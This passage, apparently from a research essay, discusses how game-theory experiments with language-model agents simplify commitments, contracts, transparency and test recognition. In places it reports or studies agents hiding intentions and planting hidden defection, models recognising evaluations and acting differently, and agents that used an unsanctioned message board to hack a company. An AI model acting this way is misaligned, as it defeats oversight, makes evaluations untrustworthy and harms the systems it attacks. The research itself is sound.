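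An open-source game avoids this difficulty by having each agent act through a separate, readable program. This is a good model of agents that hand a decision over to a short program, but not of agents that keep making decisions with their own networks.

Leskelä suggests that advanced systems could still become readable by redesigning themselves in a simpler form, because transparency would get them better deals. Early systems would then be bad at making commitments and their successors good at it. But even a perfectly readable agent could cheat if, before the redesign, it had set up something elsewhere to break the deal on its behalf.

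Agents that couldn't read each other might jointly build a much more capable system to check their intentions. This could be expensive, and greater capability might not be enough. Leskelä points out that people still mostly don't understand a roundworm with 302 neurons. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI system could reveal its exact weights, while a map of the worm's neurons doesn't give the strength of every connection. Agents could also run copies of each other in invented situations and watch for betrayal, but this works only if the copies can't tell they are being tested.

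Self-binding has a simpler weakness. As Chan and colleagues note, a user could defeat a commitment that depends on an agent's weights by shutting the agent down. A company could train its agent never to accept less than $1,000 for a product and prove this to a buyer, but if the buyer refused to pay, the company could shut the agent down and sell for $900. The company could make the commitment more credible by placing a deposit in escrow, which it would lose if it sold for less than $1,000. The agent's ability to bind itself would then depend partly on an institution, so the two kinds of ability are not sharply distinct.

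Changed goals are also hard to prove. Leskelä notes that a representative with different incentives may be just as opaque as the one who sent it.

Threats may be harder to make credible than offers. A trading partner has a reason to spend time checking a promise that would benefit both sides, but the target of a threat might refuse to look, and the threat would then have no effect. This could make commitment races less common than the simple version of Chicken suggests. The exception is a device that anyone can understand at a glance, such as a steering wheel thrown out of the window.

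### What the experimenter's rules keep constant

Outside a test, an ability would sometimes fail, use resources and help some agents more than others. Experimenters usually remove all three complications at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each simplification affects the results.

A 1.5-point penalty that sometimes fails can still deter defection if nobody knows in advance when it will fail. But if the chance of enforcement is below two thirds, the expected penalty is less than the 1 point gained by defecting. Tests with perfect enforcement could therefore overstate how well contracts would work with weaker enforcement. Researchers could check this by running the same contract at several levels of reliability. If cooperation collapsed at 90%, the agents had probably been relying on certainty instead of weighing the payoffs.

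The players usually also have common knowledge of the rule, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This can make commitments look safer than they are. Suppose A locks its wheel in the earlier game of Chicken, but B notices only 20% of the time. B yields when it notices and otherwise goes straight half the time, as it would without commitments. They then crash in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of games instead of 25%. The lock still raises A's average score from 1.5 points to 1.8. An experimenter could hide the lock from the second model in some games, or tell each model about the rule without saying whether the other knows. Duclaux and colleagues vary what programs know about each other, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test language models.

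Contracts in these games also carry no fee, which probably makes agents more willing to use them and could change which mechanism looks best. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts beat repetition by only 0.07 points per player. If each player lost 0.1 points to drafting and enforcement, and nothing else changed, repetition would score higher. Varying the fee would show whether agents notice when it exceeds the benefit of a contract.

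Giving both agents the ability to commit can make commitment look more wasteful, but also fairer, than it would be between unequal agents. In Chicken, crashes became more common when both drivers could lock their wheels. If only one can, nobody crashes, but that driver gets the larger payoff. Leskelä expects commitment ability to vary with an agent's design, history and location, so some pairs of agents would find it much easier to trust each other than others. Researchers could test the effect of unequal access by giving the ability to one model and then swapping the roles.

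The games also simplify the problem by explaining the ability in the prompt. Outside the games, an agent would have to notice that it could use an escrow service and remember to do so when it mattered. A clear explanation probably makes agents use an ability more. A fairer test might put a contract tool among a dozen unrelated tools, describe it only in the documentation, and count how many agents find it.

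The wording of the explanation matters too. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models often reversed their behaviour when the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese. When Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, swapped the order in which the prompt listed two actions, cooperation by one model, Qwen3-14B, fell by 58 percentage points. Researchers who describe a contract in only one way could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the contract.

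These games grant an agent one ability and leave its others unchanged, which is the hardest simplification to remove. An agent that had learned to read a rival's weights would probably also be better at planning and at hiding its own intentions. Results from today's games would overstate the benefit of transparency if concealment improved faster than detection, and understate it if detection improved faster. Researchers could test this by having older and newer models write code to mislead each other, and checking whether reading the code helps as much when both writer and reader improve.

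Agents can also be given an option without having the judgement to use it well. Bin Tareaf had groups of four language-model agents play a public goods game in which they could punish another player, giving up 1 point to deduct 3 of that player's. In the human experiment used for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions. With language models, it lowered final contributions for four of the nine models that could be compared. Contributions generally fell most for the models that spent the most points on punishment, and didn't change for the two models that never punished. People have a lifetime of experience with punishing and being punished, which may help them use the option well. The models were small, so larger ones might do better.

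Agents can also find ways to coordinate that nobody meant to give them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to hack the AI company Hugging Face over several days.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model might behave differently in a game because it knows the game is a test. It might cooperate to make a good impression, or defect because no one will really lose anything.

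Current models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors. But the tests were mostly standard benchmarks, not games between agents, and asking directly may make a model suspect a test when it otherwise would not.

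It is less clear whether models act on such suspicions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested in their visible reasoning, though they may sometimes have known without saying so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. But it also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. These findings don't show how much recognising a test affects bargaining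 or cooperation, but they give researchers a reason to measure it.

Models can also recognise the game itself. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models it studied knew a great deal about research on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some prompts make recognition unavoidable. The prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) named the Prisoner's Dilemma and stated its Nash equilibrium. The researchers acknowledged this problem, and for other games they used a neutral title and called the actions Circle and Square.

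Neutral names may not be enough, because a model could recognise the payoffs. A stronger check is to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer becomes a mistake. Bin Tareaf did this with 12 small open-weight models. In one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, even though defecting only lost points. In the ordinary game, people often defect in the last round, when nobody can punish them afterwards.

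Another test used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in this version the second player received 40 points for rejecting. It should therefore have rejected any offer below 40 and accepted any above. Only one model, the only one trained for reasoning, did so. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to that of people in ordinary experiments.

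But a model's ability to name a game when asked didn't predict how it played. Recognition may therefore be less of a problem than poor attention to the payoffs, at least for these models. They were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models. The method would be easy to apply to frontier models, for instance by offering them a contract that punishes cooperation and seeing whether they still sign it.

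An unvaried prompt at first misled Bin Tareaf about another result. Groups of 24 agents had to settle on a shared name from a list of ten. With several models, the groups agreed immediately, and he concluded that the models were recalling a known experiment instead of negotiating. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each saw a different order, most groups still agreed, though they took longer and showed signs of real negotiation.

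### What an artificial test is still good for

When a mechanism fails under ideal conditions, the failure is usually stronger evidence than a success would be. If agents misuse a contract that is free and always enforced, they are unlikely to do well with one that is expensive and unreliable. In CT-Bench, for example, players who depended on each other reached the goal less often with natural-language contracts than with no contract. However, a later model might have the skill that was missing.

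Rankings are useful too, provided the mechanisms would have similar costs and weaknesses outside the test. Comparing two ways of writing down the same contract is fairly safe, but comparing contracts with repeated play is less safe because only the contracts need someone to enforce them.

Granting an ability can also help researchers distinguish the effects of access from those of skill. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs used the opponent's code less over time but still had full access to it, so lack of access couldn't explain the decline. Chan and colleagues observe that commitment devices are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. Test games can help show when agents reach that point, and so when the infrastructure for these devices would be worth building.

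None of the experiments above on code reading, contracts, commitments or changed goals compares a granted ability with the same ability developed by agents on their own. Researchers could start with prediction, by giving a weak model accurate forecasts of what an opponent's program will do and comparing its play with that of a stronger model that can make equally accurate forecasts by reading the code. If the two played alike, the grant would be a good substitute for the skill. If they didn't, researchers could give the stronger model the same forecasts, to see whether the difference came from making the forecasts or from its other abilities.
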